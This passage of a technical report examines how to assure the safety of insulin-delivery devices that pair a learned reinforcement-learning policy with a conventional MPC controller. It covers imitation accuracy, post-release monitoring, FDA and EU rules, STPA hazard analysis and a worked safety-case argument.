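This second term reduced the worst errors. At one setting of J*, the researchers compared the correct dose for each simulated state with the dose stored for its nearest neighbour. Without the dose term, the two doses differed by 7.36 on average and by as much as 303. If these figures are in milliunits a minute, the unit the controller uses, a difference of 303 would add up to about 1.5 units over a five-minute step. With the strongest dose term, the average difference fell to 0.68 and the maximum to 6.45. Networks trained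 on such data were about four times as accurate as those trained on the raw data.

It is easier to show that an imitation of a controller is safe than a combination of that controller with an RL policy, because the original controller's dose is the correct answer for every input. Engineers can choose any state, including one that the simulator never reaches, run the original MPC controller on it and compare the doses. In the hotel trial, the two algorithms' recommendations for identical inputs differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. With a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, an hour of that difference would change glucose by less than 2 mg/dL. The trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), also lists three earlier randomised trials of the MPC controller in people. Only one controller set doses at a time, so there was no second dose to account for and no automatic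 handover that could fail.

An RL policy has no reference dose to match. Researchers add the policy because they want some of its doses to differ from the conventional controller's. If MPC proposes 1 unit and the learned policy proposes 3, the extra 2 units may be an overdose or a timely response to a meal, and comparing the two doses cannot show which.

A follow-up, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), tested a smaller network in six adults for seven days and compared it with their usual treatment. With the network, participants spent 66.4% of the time in range and 1.6% below range, compared with 63.3% and 0.9% with usual treatment. The researchers caution that six people are too few to generalise from.

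A separate analysis of the smaller network's doses provides the evidence that it closely copied its original. A 2026 review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, reports that 99% of the network's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's. The doses did not differ when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. If the network gives a dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% is about three doses a day, and the largest error among them matters more than the average error.

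A close copy of a controller has the same faults as the original. Once the copy starts to learn independently, the original is also no longer a reliable reference for checking it. Boris Kovatchev, who directs the Virginia centre, told UVA Health that a neural network allows the algorithm to learn from the wearer's own data. After that learning, a difference from MPC could be an improvement or an error, as with any RL policy.

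### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can supply the patient-years that trials lack. Ten thousand users contribute 10,000 patient-years in a year and would have about 500 severe lows at a rate of 5 per 100 patient-years. Chance alone would usually change that total by less than 45, so an increase of about 10% might be detectable if users reported every event.

Monitoring after release detects harm only after people have been exposed to the risk. If the learned policy doubled the rate of severe lows from 5 to 10 per 100 patient-years, 10,000 users would have about ten extra ones every week. Releasing the policy to 300 people first would limit the harm to about 15 extra events in a year. Reports are also incomplete. If users report only a quarter of severe lows, a true rate of 4 per 100 patient-years appears as 1 per 100. Without a comparison group, developers may be unable to tell whether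 a change in the rate came from the device or from the kind of people who chose it.

Monitoring can start with signs that appear before severe harm. Zhao recommends tracking the policy's actions, patient outcomes, overrides and data quality, and reviewing or withdrawing the policy if these change materially. This is another reason for a combined device to log the doses its safety check refuses. The policy could start proposing dangerous doses every day without changing the glucose records, as long as the check caught them.

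### Standards and regulation in late 2026

Several sets of rules apply to closed-loop devices, but none is specific to an RL policy combined with a conventional controller. IEC 60601-1-10 is the international standard for closed-loop controllers that regulate a patient's physiology. The FDA recommends following it in its 2023 guidance, but neither the guidance nor the standard is binding by itself. The special controls for insulin controllers do bind manufacturers who use that device class. The FDA can also authorise specified future changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

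In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation already applies. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, but a July 2026 amendment postponed them until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

| Rules | Interaction between components | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Analyse disturbances and specify the response of the whole loop | Covers the mode a device enters when a detected fault stops closed-loop control |
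| FDA closed-loop guidance | Study how control loops affect each other, and prevent switching from harming treatment | Detect unsafe conditions and let the user take over safely |
| FDA special controls | Specify and test communication between controller, sensor and pump | Maintain safe treatment when communication stops or resumes |
| Predetermined change control plan | Assess how the planned changes affect each other and the device | No separate fallback rule, but each change must pass preset tests before release |
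| EU Medical Device Regulation | Make the whole combination safe when devices work together | Reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Resist errors from interaction with people and other systems | Redundancy may include backup or fail-safe plans |

The FDA guidance comes closest to describing a combined device. It covers devices that may run several control algorithms at once or switch between them. It says manufacturers should define when each mode starts and ends, show users which mode is active, and make every mode work during foreseeable disturbances. It also suggests limiting insulin on board, or its equivalent for other treatments, and testing all combinations of adjustable settings. Such testing would be demanding for a policy that tunes 27 numbers, but it would reveal pairs of settings that are acceptable alone but dangerous together.

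However, the guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. The agency asks manufacturers to describe the training process and discuss their test plans with it, so each manufacturer has to negotiate what evidence is enough.

The special controls in the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) require clinical data from the intended users and a record of how the manufacturer has controlled every identified hazard. If the agency considers it necessary, the manufacturer must also collect data after release to monitor rare harms. In February 2026, the agency cleared Medtronic MiniMed's SmartGuard software for predicting low glucose under the same regulation (FDA, 2026).

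The detailed interface rules cover the links between the controller and other devices, such as the pump, but have no separate requirements for the link between two algorithms inside the controller. The required log must contain commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, but the list does not mention proposals that an internal check refused. A manufacturer could therefore meet the minimum logging rule and still lack the data needed to judge the learned policy.

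Fallback in these texts also differs from a backup controller in a safety proof, so a developer cannot assume that an authorised fallback mode meets the proof's requirement for a backup. According to an FDA summary reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, the Omnipod 5 enters a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data and then delivers no more than the preprogrammed background insulin. This is sensible when the device cannot measure glucose, but it may not rescue someone from an insulin overdose. In the worked example, a person at 150 mg/dL with 2 units of insulin on board has a predicted low of 90 mg/dL if the pump suspends for an hour, but 50 mg/dL if it continues the full background rate.

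### Hazard analysis with several controllers

Traditional hazard analysis often starts by looking for parts that could fail, so it can miss the doubled dose described at the start of this report, where both controllers and the pump worked as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, looks for unsafe control actions, whether or not anything has failed.

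Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what can command each part and what information comes back. For a combined insulin device, the diagram includes the learned policy, the conventional controller, the override check, the pump and the user. If the user can also inject insulin with a pen, the diagram should show this, even though the pen is not part of the device.

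Next, analysts examine four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For the command to suspend insulin, they might find the following:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The dose record omits 2 units, so the check does not suspend the pump |
| Given when harmful | A sensor falsely reads 70 mg/dL when glucose is 250, and the pump suspends |
| Given too late or in the wrong order | Both controllers order a dose before the shared record updates, and suspension follows the overdose |
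| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Insulin restarts while an earlier overdose is still acting, or stays off until ketoacidosis develops |

Finally, they work out how each case could arise. When a device has several controllers, one common cause is that their internal estimates differ, for example about insulin on board or about whether the device has detected lunch. Each cause leads to a design requirement, such as updating the dose record before the second controller reads it.

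System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can find conflicts between components that testing each component separately misses. But it does not estimate how often those conflicts will happen, and its results depend on the control structure that the analysts draw. For example, if the analysts leave out the insulin pen, they will probably overlook the insulin injected with it.

### A safety case for an insulin device

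A safety case is a structured argument that connects a safety claim to the evidence for it. For a combined insulin device, the main claim might be that, in adults using the device as labelled, severe hypoglycaemia stays below 5 events per 100 patient-years and ketoacidosis is no more common than with the conventional controller alone. This claim depends on several others.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
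|---|---|---|
| The designers have listed the important harms | STPA with engineers, clinicians and users | A harm nobody considered |
| Every learned dose passes the check | Software verification and tests with a real pump | A fault in software shared by both parts |
| The device knows the patient's state | Sensor studies, and tests with false readings and altered commands | Pen injections and blocked infusion sets |
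| The check's model covers the patient | Independent patient data, including exercise and illness | Changes in insulin sensitivity that no sensor measures |
| The backup works from every accepted state | Proof, simulation and supervised trials | Trials in people cannot safely start from the most dangerous states |
| Handovers and updates do no harm | Repeated tests with each new version | States that only the new policy reaches |

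The main claim may be less certain than any one of these suggests. If developers are 95% confident in each of the six and their doubts are independent, they can be only about 74% confident that all six are true. The rates in the main claim also need separate evidence from people, because a correct argument about the check doesn't show how often users will leave the conditions it covers.

For insulin, the claim about the patient model is probably the weakest of the six. With 99% confidence in each of the other five and 80% in that one, overall confidence would be 76%. Perfect evidence for the other five would raise it only to 80%. Better verification of the neural network would therefore add little, even though the network looks like the least trustworthy part.

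A developer can narrow the weak claim. If the check allows for correction factors up to 100 mg/dL per unit, the claim becomes that this wearer's factor does not exceed 100. If it exceeds 100 on 1% of days, the proof does not apply on three or four days a year, and the developer has to explain in the safety case what protects the wearer on those days. This could be a wider margin, an exercise sensor, or a rule that stops the device from using learned doses when glucose falls faster than predicted.

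Records from conventional devices that people already use could provide much of the evidence about insulin sensitivity before anyone uses the learned policy. They could show how often exercise or illness takes a person outside the proposed limits. Supervised trials would still have to test how the body responds to early doses that the conventional controller never gives, because the records would contain no examples of them.
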